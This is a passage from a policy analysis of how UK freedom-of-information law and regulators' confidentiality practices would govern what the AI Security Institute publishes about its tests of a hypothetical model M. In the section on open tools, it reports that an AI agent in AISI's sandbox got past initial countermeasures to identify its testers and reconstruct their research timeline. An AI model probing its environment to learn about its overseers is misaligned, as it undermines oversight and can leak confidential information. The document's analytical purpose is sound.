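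| 4. AISI's scores | Withheld (sections 22A and 43; section 24 for the exercises) | Total probably released; exercises withheld |
| 5. Attack log | Withheld (sections 24, 31 and 38) | Withheld until the water companies replace their controllers |
| 6. Incident report | Withheld (sections 31 and 41) | Partly released, if somebody has closed the hole and the police have finished |

### Appeals

A requester who is refused information can ask the department to review the decision and then complain to the regulator for free. The regulator was the Information Commissioner's Office until 30 September 2026, when it became the Information Commission. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026), it still calls itself the ICO in public, and a board now makes the decisions that one commissioner used to make. The change doesn't affect cases already under way.

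The ICO issues a decision notice, which either side can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. The tribunal can look at the withheld documents in private and decide the matter afresh. Either side can then appeal to the Upper Tribunal, but only on a point of law. Ministers can override a notice against a government department by signing a certificate. The Supreme Court made such overrides much harder in 2015, when it ruled against the government's attempt to keep the then Prince Charles's letters to ministers secret.

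An appeal would not get M's score to the journalist before the launch. Elsbury waited 11 months for a decision notice and got his tribunal ruling the following year. The tribunal also judges the public interest as it stood when the department refused the request, so M's launch after the refusal wouldn't help her appeal. She should make a new request on launch day.

### Requests about AISI so far

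Requests about AISI mostly concern its administration. In September 2024 a requester asked how it had chosen the guests for an invitation-only conference in San Francisco, how much public money would be spent on their travel and what the event would cost. DSIT's *Response* (2024), sent a week later, released some of the information. The requester complained the next day that for one group of guests he had received a description instead of the selection criteria, and DSIT disclosed the information he had asked for nine days after his complaint.

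DSIT recorded another request, which sought Matt Clifford's declarations of interest, including those for his role at AISI, because he held shares in an AI company. The consultancy Valliance asked what had come of the government's agreement with OpenAI. According to Valliance's account, reported by IT Brief UK, the answer was that no trials had taken place.

There appears to be no decision notice about a model that AISI has tested. The decisions on other departments' use of AI are a limited guide, because HMRC was asked about its own conduct, whereas AISI's file on a model is mostly about another organisation's product.

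### How a statutory bar becomes an exemption

Section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts information if another law prohibits its disclosure. The exemption is absolute, so no public interest test applies. The ICO's guidance, *Prohibitions on disclosure (section 44)*, states that the section does not cover common law duties of confidence. It therefore does not currently exempt the model information AISI holds. If Parliament brought AISI under a statutory bar such as Part 9 of the Enterprise Act, section 44 would exempt most of that information.

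A gateway, even a wide one, doesn't usually allow an authority to release information in response to a Freedom of Information request. Gateways allow disclosure for particular purposes, while a Freedom of Information release makes the information available to everyone for any purpose. The ICO also says that a gateway for an authority's "functions" covers the functions Parliament gave specifically to that authority, not the general duty on all authorities to answer requests.

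The ICO has applied the same reasoning to requests for information it holds itself. Data protection law bars the ICO from disclosing what it learns from the organisations it regulates, with an exception for disclosures necessary in the public interest. In refusing one request, the ICO said it saw no compelling public interest in disclosure, and that its staff risked criminal liability if they disclosed information without lawful authority.

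An authority may decide for itself whether to use a gateway. Gerry Morrissey asked Ofcom for detailed statistics about broadcasters' employees, which Ofcom had collected to check on equal opportunities. Ofcom had published less detailed figures and relied on its bar on disclosure to withhold the rest. Morrissey argued that Ofcom could use the gateway for its functions, because promoting equal opportunities was one of them. The Commissioner and the First-tier Tribunal both considered whether Ofcom's refusal was reasonable and decided that it was. The Upper Tribunal (2012) held that they should not have considered that question. The Commissioner can check what the bar means and whether the authority has made a decision, but only a court hearing a judicial review can rule that the decision was unreasonable. Judicial review is a much more expensive way for a journalist to challenge a refusal.

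### The argument about section 237(6)

Under section 237(6) of the Enterprise Act, Part 9 does not affect any separate duty to disclose information. Freedom of Information law creates such a duty, so on a quick reading Part 9 would not stop anyone from getting information through a request.

The Scottish Information Commissioner accepted that argument in 2006, deciding that section 237(6) permitted disclosure under Scotland's Freedom of Information Act. Dr Donald Reid had asked Dumfries and Galloway Council about requests to its trading standards department. Government departments in London disagreed with the Commissioner. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Disclosure of information and the Enterprise Act* (2007) described a rift between the two countries and said the Scottish Commissioner applied his reading to the UK's Act as well as the Scottish one.

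The Information Tribunal (2007) decided Malcolm Dey's case in April of that year. Dey had bought goods online from a company based in France and was dissatisfied with the service. He wanted to know how many complaints a government consumer service had received about the company. The OFT, which had taken over the consumer service, relied on Part 9 to withhold the number. Dey cited section 237(6) and the Scottish decision in response.

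The tribunal rejected his argument for two reasons. First, the duty to disclose in the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to information under an absolute exemption, such as section 44, so there was no duty for section 237(6) to preserve. The tribunal noted that the Scottish Commissioner had not considered the equivalent provision in his own Act. Second, section 44 covers information whose disclosure "otherwise than under this Act" is prohibited, so an official has to consider whether he could publish the information if nobody had requested it. If a request could lift the prohibition, section 44 would never exempt anything.

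I find the second reason hard to answer. The tribunal's reading still produced a harsh result for Dey, who couldn't learn how many people had complained about a trader, even though the tribunal found his public interest arguments "substantial and forceful". He also argued that the information was already public because his local council had told him how many complaints it had received, but the tribunal replied that a national figure was different information. Similarly, if M's developer announced its result of 22, this would not release any other result it had given AISI.

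The Scottish reading might still matter in some cases. If AISI came under Part 9 and sent the attack log to Scottish Water, a public body, a request to Scottish Water would fall under the Scottish Act. That Act's own safety exemption would protect the log, but the developer might have to rely on the ordinary exemptions to protect anything else AISI had sent.

The bar can also justify refusing to confirm or deny that information is held. When someone asked the OFT for its documents on Jaguar Land Rover, the Commissioner accepted that confirming it held any would breach Part 9. An AISI subject to Part 9 could likewise refuse to confirm or deny that it held information about M, without having to show that answering would harm anyone.

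### Findings that escape the bar

The renewable energy case is the best guide to what would happen to AISI's own findings. Crystal Windows and Doors, a trader in the scheme, asked the OFT why it had approved changes to the consumer code and then decided to review them. The OFT withheld nearly everything under Part 9.

Everyone agreed that the bar covers only information that "comes to" an authority, and that it stays protected when officials repeat it in their own documents. The First-tier Tribunal added that information the OFT generated itself fell outside the bar if it was new and separate, and didn't repeat or reveal what others had supplied. It ordered the release of an email, a chain of correspondence and an attachment that recorded the OFT's thinking about the review, but allowed the OFT to black out the first five words of one paragraph under section 44.

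On this approach, the bar doesn't cover AISI's opinion that M needs stronger safeguards. It probably doesn't cover the total of 37 either, since nobody could reconstruct anything the developer supplied from it. It would still cover most of the log. Other tribunals have reasoned similarly about the ombudsman who investigates complaints about councils. They held that officials don't "obtain" information by passing it to each other, although a document written inside the office can still contain barred information from outside. First-tier decisions don't bind later tribunals, so a developer could make the argument again.

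If Parliament wrote the bar to cover AISI's own findings too, the public would lose the test that would probably have led to the release of the 37 after launch.

### The 2004 Order

Parliament foresaw that older statutory bars on disclosure would weaken the Freedom of Information Act, so section 75 lets ministers repeal or relax, by order, any bar that would prevent disclosure through section 44. Ministers used this power to make the Freedom of Information (Removal and Relaxation of Statutory Prohibitions on Disclosure of Information) Order 2004, which took effect at the start of 2005, when the public first gained the right to make requests. The order relaxed bars in several older Acts, including the Health and Safety at Work Act and the Medicines Act 1968, under which the makers of Tagamet had supplied their data.

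The section 75 power covers only Acts passed before the Freedom of Information Act or in the same parliamentary session. Ministers could have used it to relax the bar on disclosure by the financial regulators, which dates from that session, but they didn't. They can't use it on the Enterprise Act, Ofcom's bar or a future AI Act. Any bar on disclosure in an AI Act will therefore need provisions in the same Act on how it interacts with the Freedom of Information Act.

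Legislation bars HMRC from disclosing a very wide range of information, but the bar exempts information from requests under section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act only if disclosure would identify the person the information is about, or let somebody work out who it is. General facts about how HMRC runs itself therefore remain open to requests. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule, although there are so few developers that it would protect almost everything about any particular model.

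### Excluding a whole body

Parliament can also leave a whole body outside the Freedom of Information Act, as it did with ARIA, the research funder that Matt Clifford chaired. When the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 created ARIA, ministers chose not to add it to the list of public authorities in Schedule 1 of the Freedom of Information Act. Opposition MPs proposed amendments to include it, but the government's majority defeated them.

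Ministers said that ARIA would be small and should spend its time finding and funding risky research, much of which would fail, and that answering requests would distract it. They added that the department funding ARIA would still have to answer requests, and that ARIA would publish annual reports and accounts.

The then Information Commissioner and the Campaign for Freedom of Information, a pressure group, objected to ARIA's exclusion from the Freedom of Information Act. They argued that ARIA would spend hundreds of millions of pounds of public money, and that the Act already had exemptions for commercial secrets and unfinished research, as well as a limit on the cost of any request. The campaign also pointed out that DARPA, the US defence research agency on which ARIA was modelled, is subject to the US Freedom of Information Act and receives only a few dozen requests a year.

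The critics had the stronger argument about cost. The ministers' better argument was that people may be less willing to back strange ideas if they expect newspapers to publish their emails, but university researchers also work under the Freedom of Information Act.

The exclusion also doesn't cover records held by ARIA's department. These include the safeguards that the department agreed for Clifford, which Liam Byrne asked it to publish, and anyone can request them. The department could still cite the exemptions, but it couldn't say that the Act didn't apply.

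AISI answers requests now because it is part of a department. If Parliament made it a statutory body, it would be excluded by default, as ARIA was, unless it was added to Schedule 1 of the Freedom of Information Act. An oversight could end the public's right to request information from AISI without a minister having to defend the decision. Most Acts that create public bodies include a line adding them to the schedule, so an omission from an AI Act would be worth a question in committee.

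### Environmental information

Environmental information falls under separate rules, the Environmental Information Regulations 2004. They cover information on energy and other factors that affect, or are likely to affect, things such as air, water and land, and on activities likely to have such effects. In 2017 the Court of Appeal held that information about the communications side of the smart meter programme could be environmental because the programme itself would affect the environment. Suppose the developer told AISI that training M used 60 gigawatt-hours of electricity. There is a good argument that a training run using that much electricity is the same kind of activity. M's filter settings don't qualify, so the Regulations would give access to only a small part of the file.

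The Environmental Information Regulations give a stronger right of access than the Freedom of Information Act because they have no equivalent of section 44, which exempts information that other legislation prohibits a public body from disclosing. Regulation 5(6) disapplies any enactment or rule of law that would prevent disclosure under the Regulations. If Part 9 covered AISI, it would protect M's score of 22 but would not, by itself, protect M's electricity consumption.

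The Cabinet Office would have to rely on the exceptions in the Regulations, which are all subject to a public interest test (apart from a separate rule for personal data) and a presumption in favour of disclosure. Some protect national security and public safety, which a single energy figure would hardly threaten. Another protects commercial information that the law makes confidential. The ICO notes that a statutory bar on disclosure can still help to show that an exception applies, and can count in the public interest test. The developer would argue that rivals could estimate M's size from its energy use. They could, at least roughly, and that might be enough to justify withholding the figure before the launch.

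A further exception protects people who volunteered information, but only if no public authority could have required them to supply it. M's developer might rely on this now, but would lose the exception as soon as an AI Act gave a regulator power to demand the figure, even if the regulator never used that power.

Neither exception protects information on emissions. If the developer ran gas turbines beside its data centre, it could not use commercial confidentiality to keep their emissions secret. Grid electricity is a harder case, because the emissions come from someone else's power station and a tribunal might not treat a figure for electricity use in gigawatt-hours as information on emissions.

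The Regulations also define a public authority more widely than the Freedom of Information Act does, so they may still cover a body that is left off Schedule 1. Information Rights and Wrongs, a blog on information law, reported that a tribunal had applied the Regulations to the certification subsidiary of the Soil Association, a charity that is not itself subject to the Act. The Regulations cover a body that carries out "functions of public administration", and someone could argue that ARIA does this when it hands out public money.

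Parliament could pass an AI Act that expressly overrode the Regulations. But the UK has signed the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information, and ministers would have to explain how keeping an electricity figure secret complied with it.

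## What the AI Security Institute publishes and withholds now

AISI can publish findings without being asked, but no Act requires it to. What the public learns about a model therefore depends on AISI's own policy and on what its agreements with developers allow.

### AISI's policy

In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised that AISI would "make its work available to the world". It listed the audiences for AISI's findings as policymakers, regulators, private companies, international partners and then the public. It also wanted AISI to "share the results, as appropriate", but did not explain who would decide what was appropriate.

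In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, narrowed the promise. It said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

Those restrictions could cover nearly all of M's file. The filter settings are proprietary, the attack log is sensitive, and some of AISI's exercises may draw on national security work. AISI did not define "sensitive", so it could also apply the word to its own score of 37. It also did not say whether information stops being sensitive after a model launches.

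This is still AISI's fullest statement on publication. When the AI Security Institute described its work on its website in June 2026, it listed "informing policymakers across the UK and allied governments" among its main tasks, but not informing the public. (The same page linked to its technical publications, so it hadn't stopped publishing.)

Developers see at least some of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) findings before anyone else. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI wrote in its first year, gives the example of a company that improves its safeguards after AISI tells it which attacks worked. AISI doesn't guarantee that this feedback is accurate. In the UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan described the purpose as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them "before they are widely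 used". That is a good reason to tell M's developer first, but it doesn't settle whether the developer can stop AISI from telling anyone else. AISI's policy neither gives developers a veto nor rules one out, so any right to object would be in the unpublished testing agreements.

### What AISI has disclosed

AISI has been much more open about some models than others. The table compares six of its publications.

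| Publication | Are the models named? | Scores and methods | What AISI held back | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for the AI Safety Summit | No | Some percentages, with an outline of the tests | Names of models and details of methods | February 2024, three months after the summit |
| First technical post on test results | No, AISI used colours instead | Scores, with an outline of the tests | Names of models and the exercises | May 2024 |
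| Joint reports with the US institute | Yes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Scores, descriptions of the tests and comparisons with other models | Exercises that AISI had written privately | About four weeks and two weeks after release |
| *Frontier AI Trends Report* | AISI combined results across models | Trends over time | Many results for individual models | December 2025, up to two years after the tests |
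| Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Findings for two kinds of hacking test, with their limits | Probably the exercises, under the 2024 policy | April 2026 |
| Letter to the Prime Minister | Not in the passages that the press quoted | Overall judgments | Evidence about particular developers | The day after the directors wrote it |

In its early publications, AISI reported test results without naming the models. It said in February 2024 that the accuracy of leading models on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years. It also asked a model for career advice for an imaginary teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the teenager's parents were affluent, and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. A careers service would have wanted to know the model's name, which would have been no use to an attacker,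 so the secrecy mainly benefited the developer. Withholding the name was still reasonable, because AISI presented these tests as demonstrations, not robust research, and it would have been unfair to embarrass one company on that basis.

The joint reports of November and December 2024 were a big step forward because they showed how a named model had done in each area and how it compared with its rivals. If AISI treated M the same way, it would publish the total of 37 out of 50 a few weeks after launch and withhold the exercises.

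The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) combines results from tests going back to November 2023. This protects individual developers fairly well, because readers can't work out one model's score from a trend. It works less well for the newest and strongest model. If AISI plotted that model's score by release date, readers could identify it from the date.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published its evaluation of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The institute found continued improvement in "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find something hidden in a computer system, and significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the institute said the model did better with more computing power,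 which suggested that further gains were likely. It also stressed that its testers had given the model explicit instructions and access to the system under controlled conditions.

Ministers wrote to businesses soon afterwards, urging boards to treat cyber security as a priority. Boards can act on such a warning without knowing which commands the model used. AISI could therefore warn businesses publicly that M is good at breaking into industrial controllers, and share the log only with the companies at risk.

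AISI published a report on agents' unsanctioned actions in August and results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. It now seems fairly willing to name a model once the developer has announced it.

Testing time doesn't fully explain the gaps between release and publication. In the approach AISI was piloting in 2024, its quickest automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Standard tests took one to two weeks, and the most thorough took several weeks. AISI has M for eight weeks before launch, so it could have a report ready on launch day. If it published later, the reason would more likely be negotiation with the developer, the removal of sensitive details or a shortage of staff.

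### Open tools and closed exercises

The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps its test exercises secret but publishes much of the software that runs them. Its testing framework, Inspect, is open source, so a university or a rival government can use it to build its own tests. In June 2026 AISI also released parts of the research software behind its evaluations in its *Engineering Playbook*. This division is sensible because outsiders can check whether the software counts correctly without seeing the exercises.

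Readers can't judge how reliable a score is from the software alone. A model may do far better if the testers give it tools, write better instructions or train it further for the task. AISI admitted in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have found the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model. Testers can also make a model look stronger than it is by practising on the exercises they later use for scoring, so AISI keeps separate sets for practice and scoring. It warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

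Readers of M's results would therefore need to know that the filters were off, how long the testers worked and how human experts did on the same exercises. AISI could publish all of that without revealing an exercise or a filter setting. If it kept its methods entirely secret, its scores would be safer to publish but much harder to interpret.

The model under test can also leak information. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had run OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Such a timeline might show which developers' models AISI had been testing, and when. If M could reconstruct one while running on its developer's computers, the developer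 might learn about a rival's launch.

### What developers say about the same tests

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. The developer decides how much the card includes about outside testing.

When Anthropic launched the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that AISI had tested the model beforehand and shared its results with the US institute. AISI published no report on that test. The model's scores appeared five months later in the joint report on its successor, but only for comparison.

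When it launched the successor, Anthropic again announced that the two institutes had tested the model, and said that its existing safety standard was still appropriate. The institutes' scores became public about four weeks later. Until then, people deciding whether to use the model had Anthropic's conclusion, which may well have been right, but none of the institutes' evidence.

Sometimes the developer discloses more than AISI does. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards. AISI could hardly have published those reports while the weaknesses remained. The public heard about them because OpenAI chose to mention them, and a company has less reason to mention reports that it ignored.

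In M's case, the developer would report 22 out of 50 in its card, and UK law would not require it to add that AISI had got 37. The developer might have a fair explanation for the gap, since it used different exercises and may have left the filters on, but customers who hadn't seen AISI's figure wouldn't know to ask for one. AISI could largely solve this by publishing its total on the same day as the card, if its agreement allowed that.

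### Tests without results

By the autumn of 2024, according to *Early lessons*, AISI had reported results for four models and had also carried out "several pre-deployment tests". It published the two joint reports soon afterwards. It never published a separate report on its June test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and there are probably other tests without one. Some results from these tests may have gone into the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, where readers can't connect them to a particular test.

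Once a model is on sale, AISI no longer has to hide that it exists, but AISI may still not say whether it tested the model. The government said AISI was evaluating the "latest models" in October 2026 but didn't name them.

AISI may also publish nothing about a model because it did not test it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House wanted American officials to review the models first, "because they're American companies". The public learned this from journalists, who can't be expected to find out about every missed test.

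In 2024 AISI said that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model and chose models by estimating their risk, using measures such as the computing power used to train them. So if a hospital is considering M and finds nothing about it on AISI's website, AISI may have tested M without publishing the results, decided that M wasn't risky enough to test, or asked for access and been refused.

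AISI could remove most of this confusion by publishing a list of the models it has tested, without scores, and updating it after each launch. Developers might object that a model's absence from the list would look bad. Customers would have good reason to think worse of a developer that had refused access, but not of one whose model AISI had been too busy to test, so the list would need to give the reason for each absence.

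### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's most prominent disclosure of 2026 was the four-page letter to the Prime Minister from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, they wrote that the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. ITPro reported that Burnham's remarks to MPs also drew on AISI's measurements. AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and AISI said that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

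Outsiders can roughly check the doubling time by running their own tests on models already on sale. The claim about self-improvement is much harder for them to check. Companies talk publicly about using AI in their own research, but AISI also has privileged access to how they develop models, and the public can't tell how much the directors relied on each source. Keeping the sources vague may have been the only way to give a warning without disclosing confidential information, but it means readers have to trust the directors' claim.

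Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, but a prime minister who found its advice inconvenient could have kept it private. 10 Downing Street said AISI would also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. These details should be easier to publish, because a standard can set out what developers ought to test and report without revealing what AISI knows about any particular developer.

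## Publishing findings drawn from confidential material

Regulators regularly publish reports based on companies' confidential information. They mainly use excision, removing the confidential material and publishing the rest. Removing material is easy, so most of their rules deal with disputes over what to remove.

### How the CMA handles a claim

When two companies want to merge, the CMA collects sales figures and business plans from them and their competitors, then publishes a decision with its reasons. The CMA's policy statement *Transparency and disclosure* (July 2026) sets out the rules for doing this. The CMA has withdrawn an older guide on the same subject.

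A company that wants information kept confidential must tell the CMA which information it considers confidential, what harm disclosure could do, and how likely and serious that harm would be. With any substantial submission, it normally also supplies a version with the confidential parts removed. The CMA does not accept blanket claims of confidentiality. It normally treats business data less than two years old and company plans as confidential, and assumes that disclosing older data is unlikely to do harm. It considers the company's arguments but makes the decision itself. When a decision is finely balanced, it looks particularly at whether somebody needs the information to get a fair hearing.

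These rules haven't stopped companies from claiming confidentiality for too much material. The CMA complained of "repeated, extensive confidentiality requests" in its *Mergers charter one year on* (2026). A company's lawyers lose little by marking an extra paragraph as confidential, but they could lose a client by missing a sensitive one.

If the CMA intends to publish something the company marked as confidential, it usually warns the company, sometimes by sending a draft. The company can complain to the person in charge of the case, and then to the Procedural Officer, who works for the CMA but is independent of the case team. The CMA's *Procedural complaints* guidance gives a company in a Competition Act investigation (into a suspected cartel, for example) five working days to apply and limits the application to five pages. The officer hears both sides and usually decides within ten working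 days, and the case team must comply. In merger and market cases the officer only gives advice, and the people who wanted to publish the passage make the final decision. If the company still objects, it has to go to court.

The binding version of this procedure would be too slow for M, because it can take nine weeks and AISI has M for only eight weeks before launch. Applicants have five days to apply, and the officer then has 20 working days to decide, plus another 20 if there are special reasons. AISI could avoid most disputes by agreeing with the developer, before testing starts, which kinds of information it will publish.

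### Ranges, redactions and confidentiality rings

The CMA often replaces a confidential figure with a range. For market shares, it uses bands of five percentage points below 10% and bands of ten points above that. With those bands, the developer's result of 22 out of 50 (44%) would be published as 40–50%, and AISI's result of 37 out of 50 (74%) as 70–80%.

Publishing a range works for market shares because a competitor gains most from the exact number. It would do little for M's developer, which objects that AISI's figure is so much higher, because ranges would show the gap just as clearly. A range for the filter settings would help an attacker, who needs to know only the bottom of the range.

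Redactions can also reveal what they hide. If AISI blacked out "water" in "controllers used by water companies", the size of the box would suggest a five-letter word. The CMA avoids this by putting a scissors symbol where it has cut text, whatever the length of the cut. Carelessness is a bigger risk. During the American court case over Microsoft's purchase of Activision in 2023, somebody blacked out Sony's figures with a marker pen, and readers could make out some of them in the scanned copy.

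Redacting too much can also delay a regulator's decision. In 2021 the CMA ordered Meta, which owns Facebook, to sell Giphy, a library of animated images. Meta appealed to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. According to City A.M.'s *Sorry Zuckerberg*, the tribunal upheld the CMA's finding on competition but considered that the CMA had given too much weight to other companies' confidentiality. It had not told Meta that Snap had bought a similar service, Gfycat. Privacy International's *Meta Platforms v Competition and Markets Authority* reports that the CMA's decision was quashed in July 2022 and that the CMA reached the same conclusion again three months later, in October.

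The CMA can show evidence to one side without publishing it. In a confidentiality ring, it gives documents to a small group, generally the parties' outside lawyers and economists, who promise not to share them with their clients without the CMA's consent. A disclosure room is stricter, because the advisers normally read the documents on the CMA's premises and must follow rules about notes and equipment.

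An AI regulator might need both. Suppose it delayed M's launch partly because a rival's model had resisted the same attacks. M's developer would want to check the comparison, but the rival would not want a competitor to see its results. The developer's outside lawyers, with a technical expert, could examine them in a disclosure room. If the dispute reached the tribunal, the rival would have to act early to protect its secrets because, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the tribunal expects arguments about confidential material to be over before any hearing that uses it.

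### Ofcom's powers and duties to publish

The Online Safety Act 2023, under which Ofcom regulates social media and search companies, contains both a duty to publish and a power to publish that Ofcom may choose not to use.

Under section 164 of the Act, Ofcom "may from time to time" publish reports on online safety. It must consider the need to leave out, as far as practicable, information about a particular company if it thinks publishing that information would or might "seriously and prejudicially affect" the company's interests. Section 26 of the Communications Act 2003 has nearly the same wording for the consumer information that Ofcom publishes. Like section 244 of the Enterprise Act 2002, these provisions require a regulator to consider harm but let it publish anyway if it has a good reason.

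Section 149 of the Online Safety Act 2023 requires Ofcom to name a company once it has made a final decision that the company broke the rules, or has fined it. Ofcom must also describe the failure and its own response. But it "may not publish" anything it considers confidential, under the same test of serious harm, or otherwise unsuitable for publication. If Ofcom has issued only a provisional notice, it may choose to name the company and give its reasons.

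Ofcom has more freedom to include damaging details in an optional report than in a compulsory notice. The duty to publish a notice guarantees the public a minimum of information, and the ban on confidential matter makes that minimum safe to publish every time. A similar duty for M might require AISI to publish M's name, the fact that AISI tested it and the total score, and leave the rest to AISI's discretion. A duty would also change AISI's negotiations with developers. Officials who only have a power to publish can give way to a developer that threatens to withdraw from testing. If they had a duty, they could argue about the wording but would have to publish.

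Ofcom asks companies to mark confidential information and explain why it is confidential, and normally contacts them before publishing any of it. The test depends on Ofcom's own opinion, so a company that disagrees must persuade a judge that the opinion was unlawful, which is much harder than showing that another regulator might have decided differently.

### Medicines regulators

Medicines are a closer parallel to AI models, because a company gives the regulator its test results before the product goes on sale and the regulator reaches its own view of them.

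In Britain the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) must publish an assessment report on each medicine it licenses, after removing commercially confidential information. A typical report covers how the company makes the medicine, what the laboratory and clinical studies found, and why the agency thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. It leaves out manufacturing details that would help a competitor.

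The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also publishes assessment reports, including those on medicines it has rejected. Under a policy adopted in 2014, it publishes much of the clinical evidence that companies submit. The company proposes redactions, justifies each one, and removes details that could identify patients. The EMA accepts or rejects the redactions, and a company that objects can sue in the EU's General Court. Readers must register, and those who want to download the reports must identify themselves and agree to use them only for non-commercial research. The work takes a lot of staff time. The EMA suspended most of it in 2018, while preparing to leave London because of Brexit, and did not restart it until 2023.

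The main court ruling on these files came from requests for documents, not from the 2014 policy. The EMA decided to release a clinical study report from PTC Therapeutics with some passages blacked out. PTC argued that the whole report should be presumed confidential, and MSD, which makes a veterinary medicine, argued the same about its toxicology reports. The Court of Justice rejected both appeals in January 2020 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents*, 2020). An EU body may presume that a whole category of documents is confidential, but it cannot be forced to, and it can always examine a document passage by passage.

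The court also required a company that objects to identify the passages and explain how releasing them could harm it in practice. A general claim that competitors might misuse the data isn't enough. The company must give this explanation before the agency decides, because the court judges the decision on what the agency knew at the time. PTC had not done so, and witness statements that arrived after the decision couldn't help its case.

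Bore (2020), in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*, notes that the court disagreed with its Advocate General, the official who advises it. The case concerned a law on access to EU bodies' documents, so it doesn't decide what a British regulator must do, but its approach would suit M's file. The developer would have to say that line 14 reveals the filter threshold and explain what a rival or an attacker could do with it, rather than just label the file a trade secret.

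| Regulator | Who makes the claim, and how | Who decides | How the company can challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | The company marks the information and explains the harm | The CMA | Procedural Officer (binding in Competition Act cases, advisory in merger and market cases), then the courts |
| Ofcom | The company marks the information and explains the claim | Ofcom, by asking whether publication would or might do serious harm | Judicial review |
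| MHRA | The company points out commercially confidential information | The MHRA | Judicial review |
| EMA | The company proposes redactions and justifies each one | The EMA | The EU's General Court |

### Notice, delay and defamation

A regulator that intends to criticise a company normally gives it some warning. The CMA aims to show parties the content of an announcement in advance, in confidence, but doesn't usually discuss the text of press releases with them. If the news could move share prices, it tells the company the evening before, after the markets close, and sends the text at least an hour before publication, which is generally at 7 a.m. Ofcom has a weaker duty under section 149, which only requires it to notify the company that it has published.

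Inquiries often give longer notice by letting the people they criticise respond before the report comes out. Lawyers call this Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who sued inspectors in the 1970s over their reports on his business. The Court of Appeal held that the inspectors had to put the substance of the allegations to him, but not their provisional conclusions. M's developer should have a chance to correct mistakes, such as a tester having used an old version of M, but it has no similar claim to negotiate the conclusions. A fixed period of perhaps five working days would be enough for a short report, and would stop the developer from using the notice period to delay publication.

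Delay can be better than redaction when the information will soon lose its value, as with M's release date. But the right delay depends on the reason for secrecy. The CMA's two-year rule suits sales figures, but two years might be too short for the attack log. AISI should therefore tie publication of each item to an event, such as the launch or the fixing of a security hole, rather than to a date.

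Publishing a bad result can also lead to a defamation claim. Parliament has given the CMA's merger decisions and reports absolute privilege, which defeats a defamation claim even if the statement is false and malicious. Qualified privilege is weaker, because a claimant who proves malice can still win. Under the Defamation Act 1996, journalists have qualified privilege when they fairly and accurately summarise official notices to the public.

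AISI has no statutory privilege of its own, so it would rely on the ordinary defamation defences, which are fairly good. A developer that trades for profit must first show that the report caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. AISI could then prove that M completed 37 exercises, or argue that "M's safeguards are weak" is an honest opinion based on facts it has stated. It could also argue that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. A further privilege covers peer-reviewed articles in scientific journals, but not posts on AISI's own website. None of this would help against a claim for breach of confidence, where truth is no defence.

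### Hiding one developer among several

Regulators can sometimes avoid having to cut confidential material by combining companies' data or removing their names. The CMA may not warn a company before disclosing data in this form. Both methods depend on the data covering enough companies, and there are few frontier developers.

Published averages can reveal individual scores. Suppose AISI reports that four models completed an average of 50% of its hacking exercises, then later adds a fifth model, M, and reports an average of 54.8%. The first four scores add up to 200 and all five add up to 274, so readers can work out that M got 74%, or 37 out of 50. If an average covers only two developers, each can use its own score to work out the other's. Statistical agencies deal with this by suppressing any figure based on too few contributors, but if AISI did the same, it would have to suppress most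 of its results.

An alternative is to let selected outsiders see the evidence and publish only their conclusions. The Office for National Statistics does this with sensitive personal data. It accredits researchers, approves their projects, makes them work in a secure setting and checks their results before the results leave it. Section 164 of the Online Safety Act lists a report on researchers' access to information among those that Ofcom publishes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave ministers the power to make online services provide information to researchers.

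Vetted researchers could repeat AISI's count of 37 and judge whether the exercises were a fair test. They would be hard to find because many people who understand frontier models work for the developers or hope to. The CMA's lawyers can lose their licence to practise if they break a promise of confidentiality, whereas a computer scientist who has seen M's threshold has no professional regulator. Researchers would also need freedom to publish conclusions that embarrass AISI, so somebody outside the testing team should check their results, and only for secrets.

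### Dangerous findings

All these procedures start when a company claims that publication would harm it. For the attack log, there might be no such claim, since the manufacturer of the controllers may not know the log exists. AISI itself would have to check for dangerous information, even in passages that nobody had marked.

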